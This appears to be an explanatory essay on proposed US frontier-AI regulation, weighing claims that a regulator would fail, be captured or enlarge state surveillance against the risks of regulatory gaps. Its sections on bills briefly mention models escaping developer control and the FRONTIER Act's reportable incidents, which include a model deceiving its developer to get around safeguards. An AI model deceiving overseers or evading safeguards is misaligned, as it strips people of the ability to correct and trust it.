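# Would a government AI regulator fail, or create a surveillance state? The objections weighed against the risks of regulatory gaps

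## What a government AI regulator would do

A government AI regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for AI developers, check compliance or enforce the rules. Proposals for one focus on frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Supporters fear that these models could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape their developer's control. The US Congress has not created a regulator of this kind, though several bills before it would.

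Critics argue that legislatures and agencies lack the competence to regulate AI, and that enforcement would expand the state's power. In the worst case, they say, the result would be a surveillance state, which routinely monitors the general population and can use what it learns to control people. Supporters answer that leaving frontier AI development unregulated is more dangerous. Much depends on which powers the regulator would have, since some would affect only a handful of companies while others would apply far more widely.

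### What the rules attach to

A developer trains a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations, or operations, over text, images and other data until the model's internal numbers, called parameters, yield useful output. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This kind of cut-off is called a compute threshold, where "compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running a model.

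A compute threshold is practical because a company knows how much compute it has bought before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But compute is only a proxy for risk, and some smaller models can be dangerous too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues from about the end of 2023, pointed out that much smaller models, of a different type from chatbots, can predict new toxic compounds. Governments also continue to disagree over definitions and scope, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American state bills with foreign rules.

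Most American bills also set a financial threshold. A June 2026 draft applied its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a well-funded lab with no sales could then train frontier models without being subject to those duties. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending, and the commentary estimates that its heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies.

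Rules can apply to developers, models, chips or uses. Developers are few, and they hold the test results and security records that an official would want to see. A duty on the developer also covers the period before release, when harm can start. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that began in an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

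A rule on AI models covers a capability no matter who owns the model. It is harder to enforce on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. Officials can count chips more easily than software, because chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Rules on use are the oldest kind, since fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, but they apply only once somebody uses a system.

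Some harms may be best controlled by regulating something other than AI. Guha and colleagues suggested that a government worried about bioweapons might do better to monitor laboratories and suppliers of raw materials than to restrict language models.

### The tools, from lightest to heaviest

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish documents about its own safety work. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, distinguishes frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks, from model cards, which accompany the release of a particular model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California already requires large developers to publish a framework. California's statute counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER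 Act* (2026) uses the same two figures. The state learns only what the company writes down, minus whatever the law lets the company redact. It cannot block a model's release on that basis, but it can fine a company for breaking its published framework if the law makes the framework binding.

Registration gives the state a list of who is building frontier models, which can be hard to know when a lab has nothing on sale. A registry doesn't block anything by itself, but officials can use it to direct their other demands. Guha and colleagues expected even registration to run into problems with the volume of filings, evasion, and coordination between agencies.

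Incident reporting gives officials information that a company might prefer to keep private. Reportable events under the FRONTIER Act include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. Officials learn of a problem only after something has gone wrong, and how much they learn depends on how the law is worded. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require reports within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. The Hugging Face breach might not have counted under that wording. Even Guha and colleagues, who caution against a rush to regulate, recommend incident reporting.

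In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's claims. A simple audit checks whether the developer did what its framework promised. A more demanding one assesses whether the promises were good enough, and the FRONTIER Act would give that job to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Audits show the state whether a developer's documents are accurate, and auditors can see what the public versions leave out. But an audit can stop a developer only indirectly, because someone else has to act on a bad finding by issuing a penalty or an order. Auditors are also in short supply. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulation, acknowledges that no independent private market for this work exists yet and proposes that the government do it at first.

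Pre-release testing gives officials access to the model itself, so they may discover something the company did not know. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to develop a voluntary version, with government access for up to 30 days, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would require testing by the National Security Agency. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

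That exception separates the bill from licensing, which forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, without prior government permission. If the agency does nothing, the model cannot go ahead. The state can also demand almost any information as a condition of a licence, so licensing can give it extensive knowledge as well as control. Guha and colleagues warned that standards would be difficult to set for a technology with no fixed application, and that licences might protect established firms from newcomers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than licensing by creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspending advanced development until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently banning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

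Recall, or shutdown, applies to a model already in operation. Officials need reports, audits or tests to know when to order one, because the order itself gives them no information. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for limited periods, subject to court review, while the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut models down. Either order could work on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it would not switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

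Chip tracking is the form of regulation furthest removed from the AI developer. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, describes. The government would learn where the chips are but nothing about what they compute. It could stop the next shipment, since the Commerce Department already has broad authority to block exports. Some Chinese firms get around export limits by renting chips in foreign data centres. One way to close that gap is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires sellers to identify their customers and keep or report the records.

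A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would block far less activity than a licensing requirement, but it could put many people who have never trained a frontier model into official records. A regulator's powers to forbid and to monitor do not increase at the same rate across this list, so an objection to one may have little force against the other.

### Who does this now, and where Congress stands

Three public bodies already do some of what an AI regulator would do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with developers. Its appropriation was $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models by agreement and cannot compel a developer to hand one over. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose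 models under the EU's AI Act, and is the only one of the three with a binding law to enforce.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for majority leader that the winner should have a plan for "responsible regulation" on day one, and he proposed a select committee on AI.

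His colleagues have not agreed on that route. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press report, found some incoming committee chairs noncommittal. It also quoted Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk. President Trump has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed, and he can veto a bill. Democrats lack the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him, so creating a regulator in the next two years would require either his signature or many Republican votes.

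Bills already proposed include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the American AI Security Act and the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447). The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, but the board would have no power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim back a permanent AI safety board within the Commerce Department. Sanders plans to revive his bill in January.

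As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would use preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to bar states from adding new frontier-safety duties. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released a summary of changes that would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared. According to Lau and colleagues, the other sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

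### Four claims that need separating

Arguments over these bills tend to conflate four claims that each need separate evidence: that a regulator would not work, that officials would abuse it, that it would need mass monitoring, and that having no regulator is worse.

The objection that a regulator would not work concerns its methods and the people using them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The lack of methods matters most for audit, testing and licensing, where somebody has to judge whether a model is safe, and much less for a registry. A regulator with good methods can also fail through regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the regulator to serve the industry's interests.

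Abusing regulatory power requires no technical skill. An official with discretionary power, the power to act case by case with few fixed criteria or procedures, could delay a disfavoured company's licence without understanding its model. Evidence that agencies are incompetent should therefore not reassure people who worry that they are malicious. The choice of agency also matters. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. Hendrix and Jackson list a letter that 27 House Democrats sent in November to the department's technology contractors about the risk of a broader surveillance apparatus.

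Even an honest regulator could end up doing mass monitoring if enforcement required it. If frontier training stays with about five companies in very large data centres, inspectors can visit those sites. But if dangerous capabilities spread to open-weight models on ordinary hardware, a government determined to prevent every misuse would have to monitor far more machines and the people who own them.

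Describing the dangers of AI is not enough to show that having no regulator would be worse than having one. Hickenlooper's letter lists war, blackouts and acts of terror among the risks and warns that each day of Senate inaction brings them closer. He would also have to show that a regulator would reduce those risks enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Critics who show that regulators make mistakes still have to show that the country would be safer without one.

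People sometimes combine these claims in unusual ways. Merve Hickok, who favours regulation, told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage AI's consequences, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. She saw that as a reason to build the expertise. Someone else might think the agencies are capable and fear them for that reason.

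Part of the dispute is about values, above all how much risk of state abuse a person will accept in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe. The rest turns on four questions of fact:

1. Can governments judge frontier AI competently, with their own staff or with outsiders they can trust? If they cannot, the heavier tools become guesswork with penalties attached.
2. How much would enforcement have to watch? The surveillance charge is weak if the answer is a few companies and their data centres, and strong if it is computing in general.
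3. Do governments turn powers over AI to other ends? Safeguards on paper count for little if officials regularly get around them.
4. What do existing law and voluntary commitments leave uncovered? The case for a new body rests on regulatory gaps, meaning serious risks that no binding rule addresses or that no authority has the power or means to act on. If those gaps are small, even a modest danger of abuse could outweigh the benefit of filling them.

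## The case that a regulator would not work

People doubt that an AI regulator would work for several reasons. A few of these would count against having any regulator at all, but most count only against a particular kind, such as a single agency for every use of AI or one that issues licences. Nearly all of the best-known critics want some rules.

Much of the argument took shape in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licences, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023). Several critics were responding to him, so they attack licensing more than any lighter form of regulation.

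### Who has the knowledge

Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, said of AI oversight that "there's no one in government who can get it right." He preferred to let the companies set reasonable limits for themselves. Brookings quotes his remark but rejects it.

His remark covers both legislators and the officials who would staff an agency. Ignorance among legislators matters less than it might seem, because they delegate technical judgement in every field. Congress passes a law that sets a goal and some limits, and the agency applying it hires pharmacologists to assess drug trials or nuclear engineers to check reactor designs. Congress still has to make some hard choices, though. Guha and colleagues warn that if it enacts only general principles, companies and officials will decide which goals to sacrifice when they conflict.

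In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (R Street Institute, 2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American critics of technology regulation, argue that the usual reason for creating an agency, the need for specialised expertise, does not apply to AI. AI engineers share a core of technical knowledge, but deciding how police should use AI takes different knowledge from deciding how a game studio should, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. They say an agency covering every use would become a "shadow legislator".

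That is a good argument against an economy-wide regulator. It has less force against a body that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier models, which would specialize in finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Most of the bills now before Congress are closer to the narrow kind.

Officials' lack of expertise is a harder problem. Developers know far more about their models than any outsider does, and governments struggle to hire people who could catch up. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022, according to Guha and colleagues. But agencies often develop expertise after they are given a mandate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved more than 500 by October 2022, and the essay treats that experience as relevant to licensing AI. An agency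 with no AI duties has little reason to hire AI specialists and no right to see a company's test results.

The FDA is a limited precedent for an AI regulator, since a frontier model has countless possible uses and a medical device has only one. A new agency might also recruit its experts from older agencies that need them. Still, a shortage of experts is mainly a reason to begin with duties that require few of them. It would justify having no regulator only if government could neither train nor borrow experts, and judging that requires evidence about how agencies have performed.

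### Rules that go out of date

Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so Thierer and Chilson expect many compulsory audits to be obsolete before anyone finishes them. They add that every official sign-off gives opponents of AI another chance to block it.

Technical standards take even longer than audits. Guha and colleagues give the example of fingerprint matching, which American government researchers began to study in 1967. The first standard appeared in 1986, and the government did not collect ten fingerprints from visitors at all visa offices and airports until 2008. Criteria for regulating AI can become outdated much faster. One proposal from 2023 would have required developers to register any model that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, a rule that would now cover ordinary chatbots.

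Brookings argues instead that the speed of AI is a reason to create a dedicated agency that can adapt quickly. Congress could put the goal in a statute and let officials revise the details. That would give officials more discretionary power, so a regulator designed to satisfy critics who think it would be too slow may alarm those who want to limit such power because they fear abuse by the state.

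Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, worries that bad rules will stay in force. In a 2025 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. He gave the example of openly released models, which might stop a few AI companies from becoming too powerful. If so, a rule that discouraged them would do lasting damage. But they might also turn out to be a terrible idea, and Ball said nobody knows enough yet to tell.

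No one knows how future models will learn, either. Ball thinks today's approach to governing them would need little change if they simply take in much longer prompts, but they will bring different risks if they update their own parameters as they work. He makes an exception for threats that experts can already specify. For instance, quantum computers could break existing encryption, so it made sense for the US government to set standards for a replacement in advance.

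Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, answered that a government that waits for certainty may act too late, because institutions take time to build and AI will not stop changing soon. Officials can also test and correct early rules before much depends on them. This second point assumes that legislatures fix their mistakes, and Wiblin conceded that they often leave rules alone once they have passed them.

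Ball's own record shows the limits of his argument. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, but supported its milder successor, SB 53, which became the state's disclosure law. Between the two bills, OpenAI released o1-preview, whose reasoning convinced him that capabilities would rise quickly. So he objects to taking large steps too soon, but by 2025 he no longer considered a modest law premature.

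Guha and colleagues argue for patience by pointing to a similar alarm in 2010 over synthetic biology, the design of organisms from manufactured DNA. Commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses at home, and some wanted to restrict the know-how, but the predicted disasters did not happen. One false alarm is weak evidence about AI, particularly when the technologies differ so much.

### Rules that miss the harm

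Even a well-informed regulator with up-to-date rules could fail by regulating the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues call this the "regulatory alignment problem", after the alignment problem in AI research, which is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want. Lawmakers choose a rule to serve a value, such as safety, and companies change their behaviour in response. The rule may not suit the value, or the new behaviour may defeat the rule's purpose. Guha and colleagues call either failure a regulatory mismatch, or "vertical misalignment".

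In hiring, for example, American regulators see a warning sign of discrimination when an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Companies often try to meet that threshold by discarding any data that correlates with group membership, which may include the best predictor of job performance.

The essay's main example is biological weapons. If a government restricted large language models, attackers could turn to smaller or privately held ones, where officials would be less likely to notice them. Guha and colleagues also found that Wikipedia offered pointers much like those students had obtained from chatbots in a widely reported experiment. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so somebody would need to repeat the comparison. Still, restricting a model is worthwhile only if it adds materially to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

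The other half of the problem is conflict between values, or "horizontal misalignment". An auditor who wants to know whether a system discriminates by race needs data on race, but privacy rules discourage agencies from collecting it. Of 25 federal agencies, 21 cited data problems that hindered their equity assessments. When lawmakers promise fairness, privacy, accuracy and openness together, they leave somebody else to choose between them. Without a regulator, the conflict would remain, and developers would make the choice in private.

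Guha and colleagues assessed four regulatory tools for technical feasibility, meaning that the necessary methods exist, and institutional feasibility, meaning that the government could run the scheme. They found obstacles of both kinds for every tool.

| Tool | Technical obstacles | Institutional obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to produce the information, such as the reason a model gave a particular answer | Officials need expertise to know what to ask for, and staff to check the replies |
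| Registration | Researchers have no agreed way to measure which models pose a catastrophic risk | Officials could face too many filings to check, and no single agency has authority over all AI |
| Licensing | Frequent updates make it unclear when a developer must apply again | The agency must write criteria, review applications and catch violators, including some abroad |
| Auditing | Auditors lack common standards for qualities such as fairness | Private auditors may depend on the companies they audit, and public ones are short of staff |

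A licensing agency has to decide in advance what makes a model acceptable, whereas an agency enforcing a disclosure rule can ask for everything "relevant" and leave the company to work out what that covers.

Definitions cause trouble even when agencies only have to list their uses of AI. When the White House told federal agencies to publish such lists, Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. Thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them, as Nvidia did when it designed slower chips to meet American export limits. A model can also cross a threshold after officials have cleared it, because people can add capabilities through further training, better prompts or connections to other software. Ball expects compute thresholds to "age really poorly", including the one in SB 53, which is the same as the FRONTIER Act's.

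The harm from a bad threshold depends on the duty attached to it. If a regulator uses the threshold only to decide who must file a report, the developer of a harmless model above it has some extra paperwork. If the regulator uses it to decide who may train a model at all, the same error stops useful work. In both cases the threshold misses dangerous models below it, so the regulator would need another way to find them.

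Guha and colleagues advise against a new agency for all of AI because at least eight existing agencies already regulate parts of it, but they don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Besides incident reporting, they favour independent audits, with the auditors overseen by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies.

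### Capability beyond the regulator's reach

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, come closer to ruling out a whole form of regulation. They wrote *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* for AI as Normal Technology when GPT-4 was the leading model. They argue that malicious developers can ignore a licensing requirement. To catch them, a government would have to monitor the data centres where models are trained. But the cost of training a model to any given level of ability keeps falling, so more people can afford to do it. Monitoring would have to become "increasingly draconian" to keep up, and would need extraordinary international cooperation. Licensing would delay the problem by "a few years" at most.

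This is a strong argument against trying to keep a particular capability out of circulation permanently, but a weaker one against supervising whichever models are the most advanced at the time. New capabilities tend to appear first in those models, which remain expensive to train even as older capabilities become cheap. A regulator that learned of a dangerous capability in one of them could warn others before it spread.

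A delay of a few years may also be worthwhile. Software companies could use the time to repair vulnerable systems, and health agencies could prepare for new pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate the value of such a delay. Although they argue against licensing, they accept that openly released models carry risks and need guardrails.

### Who shapes the rules

A regulator with enough experts and sensible rules could still end up serving the companies it regulates, a problem known as regulatory capture. Thierer and Chilson think that single-industry agencies run the highest risk, partly because they share established companies' interest in avoiding disruption. Leading AI companies would help to design the first rules, and could favour requirements that newcomers could not afford. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the companies' lobbying for licences as capture already in progress. Even Brookings,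 which supports a dedicated agency, compares a federal licence to a moat that protects established companies from competition.

Drug approval shows how high the barrier could become. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new medicine to market, though that figure includes research as well as regulatory compliance. A high compute threshold would spare most start-ups, but one that wanted to compete at the frontier would eventually have to pay the full cost.

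Having fewer developers could also make AI less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if thousands of products run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Outside researchers often find flaws that a developer has missed, and strict licensing could reduce the number of researchers looking. Guha and colleagues give the example of OSS-Fuzz, a project that scans publicly available software for faults and had found more than 30,000 by 2023.

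A company's support for regulation is ambiguous evidence of regulatory capture, because that support depends on the terms. Brookings notes that Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency and, nine days later, said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law. He evidently did not expect every regulator to serve his company's interests.

The risk of capture is also a poor argument for Schmidt's alternative, self-regulation, which would let companies write the rules for their own benefit openly. The risk is a better argument for a regulator with protections against industry influence, and some protections have worked elsewhere. In an experiment in India that Guha and colleagues cite, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when their pay did not come from the companies they audited.

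Ball fears that other interest groups would capture the regulator. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a body to oversee frontier developers. He expected that teachers, actors, therapists and others whose jobs are threatened by AI would press any such body to protect them, distracting it from preventing catastrophes. He would rather have several independent verification organisations supervise developers, with the government occasionally auditing their work. This might shield the supervisors from some political pressure, but they would still have to find the same scarce experts and resist influence from the companies they supervise.

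## The case that a regulator would enlarge state power

Some critics would worry more if a government hired good experts, kept its AI rules up to date and resisted pressure from industry, because a competent regulator can do more with its powers. Many of them accept that AI carries risks, but they count an oppressive state among the worst things that can happen to a society. They also doubt that officials will keep using a new power only for its original purpose.

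Critics fear that AI regulation could lead to excessive state power in four ways. Enforcement may require officials to monitor chips, data centres and users. Licensing gives officials a way to pressure companies they dislike. Control over AI models can become control over what people say and learn. And if only the state is allowed to have the strongest AI, citizens may lose the ability to remove their government. Each risk depends on different conditions, so a law could create one without creating the others.

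### Watching chips, data centres and users

A ban on unlicensed training works only if the government can find the people who ignore it. Thierer thinks this would take "Orwellian" surveillance and doubts that China would follow the same rules, according to a TIME article excerpted in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. In a post in *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he warned that policymakers might accept authoritarian control over computing and science, which he called "a very real existential risk", to avoid a hypothetical one from AI with general human-level abilities. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. But nobody has yet seen AI regulation produce an authoritarian state, so that danger is hypothetical too, and Thierer's contrast doesn't establish which is more likely.

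Some people who take the danger from AI seriously share his worry. Supporters of strict controls on compute often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and an inspector can check that it goes to a power station without learning how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and nobody has found a way to identify the dangerous ones while keeping nearly all the others private. Whoever ran a strict worldwide scheme would control a resource that much of the economy needs, and could use that control to make their own rule permanent. On this view, people who describe a slowdown in AI as only a delay in its benefits overlook its largest drawback. The argument is compatible with milder measures, such as export limits and know-your-customer rules.

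Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most detailed account of mass surveillance as a safety measure, and Bostrom thinks it might be worth its harms. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would be close to hopeless, and threats of punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 potential attackers, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance.

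To prevent attacks, Bostrom argues, states would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing one. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software reviews the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he calculates, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

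He does not recommend building this system. He says it is an open question whether a black ball exists, and he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else afraid to be unconventional. Even a system kept on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. But he points out that a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, too little time to build such a system from nothing.

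The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is reassuring only if their number is very close to zero, since one attacker might be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

Bostrom's argument applies to technology in general, and it would justify monitoring everyone's computers only if three demanding conditions held. A model that ran on widely owned hardware would have to make mass killing easy, the government would have to aim to prevent almost every attempt because even one success would be intolerable, and it would have to lack a narrower way to block the attack. A narrower way may exist for biological weapons. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine.

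### A lever over disfavoured companies

Officials who control a licence can put pressure on a company without surveillance. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model earns nothing from it until release, so a few months' delay may hurt more than a fine. An official can cause that delay without refusing the licence, by asking for another round of tests or letting the application wait. The company can work out for itself that it would do better to drop a lawsuit or stop criticising the president, and a court would have trouble reviewing a threat that the official never stated.

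This route works only if the company needs the government's approval to operate, the criteria are vague enough to hide an improper motive, the courts are too slow or too deferential to help, and somebody in office wants to abuse the power. Legislators can change some of these conditions. The missed-deadline exception in the American AI Security Act, for instance, would make delay a less effective way to pressure a company. A duty to publish a safety framework gives officials less leverage than a licence does, although they could still enforce it selectively.

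Refusing to create a regulator would not remove the danger, since governments can also use contracts, export rules and emergency powers against a company. In 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic, a leading AI developer, without a licensing law. Critics can reasonably reply that licensing would give officials another power, and a particularly convenient one.

### Control over speech and information

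After ChatGPT appeared, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, proposed an International Agency for AI in *The Economist*. Among other things, the agency would bring experts together to develop tools against misinformation, and it might consider how to penalise people who spread it widely. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objected that this would give experts power over what counts as true. Although the agency itself would punish nobody, a president or a king who wanted to silence a critic could cite its findings and claim that a neutral body had made the judgement.

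The Reason Foundation also rejected the proposal's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. States agree to those inspections, and the inspectors have definite things to measure. Generative AI has a vast number of users, who never signed an agreement and whose purposes nobody can list in advance. The foundation warned that an agency that tried to govern them could help a government monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses.

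These objections are strong against an agency with authority over misinformation, but weaker against one that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because officials can answer that question without deciding which political opinions are true. The Reason Foundation's broader claim, that experts will abuse any power "sooner or later", would also count against food inspectors.

Romania offers a historical example. Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?* recounts that in 1983 the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu enforced a law that made typewriter owners ask the police for permission to keep their machines. The apparent purpose was to stop leaflets that criticised the government. A Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty *Situation Report* covered the new restrictions on 18 April 1983. Successful applicants had to give the authorities a sample of the machine's letters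 and numbers, which could help the police trace an anonymous leaflet. The police denied typewriters to people with criminal records and to anyone who posed "a danger to public order or state security". An owner who lost a licence could appeal once and had ten days to sell the machine to a state shop.

The Romanian law combined a register, a licence and control over speech, and Pessimists Archive suggests keeping it in mind when debating language models. But it covered every typewriter owner and was part of a much larger system of repression. An account of Ceaușescu's Romania in The New York Review of Books described secret police officers with permanent desks at virtually every business. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would regulate the companies that make the largest models, and nobody would need permission to use a chatbot.

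In one respect, though, AI would give a censor more control than typewriters did. An AI developer can train a model to avoid a subject or slant its answers for everyone who uses it, whereas no factory could build a typewriter that blocked criticism of Ceaușescu. An official with influence over a few developers could therefore shape what millions of people read without confronting any of those readers.

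For that to happen, the regulator's powers would have to cover what models say about public affairs, either explicitly or through a vague word such as "harmful". People would also have to depend on a few models for information, with no easy way to switch to foreign or open-weight ones. A rule that made open-weight models illegal would therefore make this outcome more likely, even if the rule were aimed only at weapons.

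### A government that nobody can remove

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and soldiers, police officers and clerks sometimes refuse. A government with highly capable AI might need far fewer of them. If it also prevented everyone else from having similarly powerful AI, its opponents might be unable to resist it.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that to last, a totalitarian state would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. No state has come close to doing both. But the non-profit thinks there is some chance that advanced AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make it possible.

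The economist Bryan Caplan examined why earlier totalitarian regimes did not last in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour and control nearly every part of life, and he attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths in the twentieth century to them. Military defeat ended Nazi rule. In the Soviet Union and China, Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Caplan argues that economic failure did not force them to, because both regimes were very secure while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

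He thinks the new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by closing its borders, but then it learns little from abroad and falls behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no rivals and no freer country to compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that a world government's victims could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

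Caplan's chapter gives less support to fears about surveillance than critics of AI regulation might expect. He argues that better surveillance would make dissent easier to find but would probably not make totalitarian rule last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation afraid. He sees secret doubters inside the ruling party as the serious threat to such a regime, and he worries that brain scans and genetic tests could expose them before they rise to the top. AI that reliably judged officials' loyalty from their messages might also expose them, although Caplan does not consider this.

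Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. In a future with cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, he put the chance at 3% if parents remained free to use it as they wished and 10% if governments regulated it extensively. His general advice is to let individuals use new technology freely and to scrutinise its use by governments.

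Caplan admits that these numbers are guesses, but they reflect his view that the merging of countries is far more dangerous than any rule a single country might adopt. A national AI regulator would not reduce the number of countries. In 2008 he also doubted that one nation could use a breakthrough in AI to rule the world, because modern communications would spread the secret too quickly. But today's frontier models also require scarce chips and enormous data centres, so a leader might keep its advantage for longer than he assumed. On the blog Econlib (2008), Caplan called the totalitarian scenario worth thinking about but said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

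Thierer opposes a global AI authority for a different reason. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, his 2023 study for the R Street Institute, calls the idea "both unwise and unlikely to work" because no major power will give up AI while its adversaries continue to pursue it. He favours continuous communication and cooperation between countries, developers and professional bodies. If he is right about the major powers, a worldwide tyranny built on AI regulation is also unlikely. The remaining danger is that a failed attempt at global control would leave strict controls in place within individual countries.

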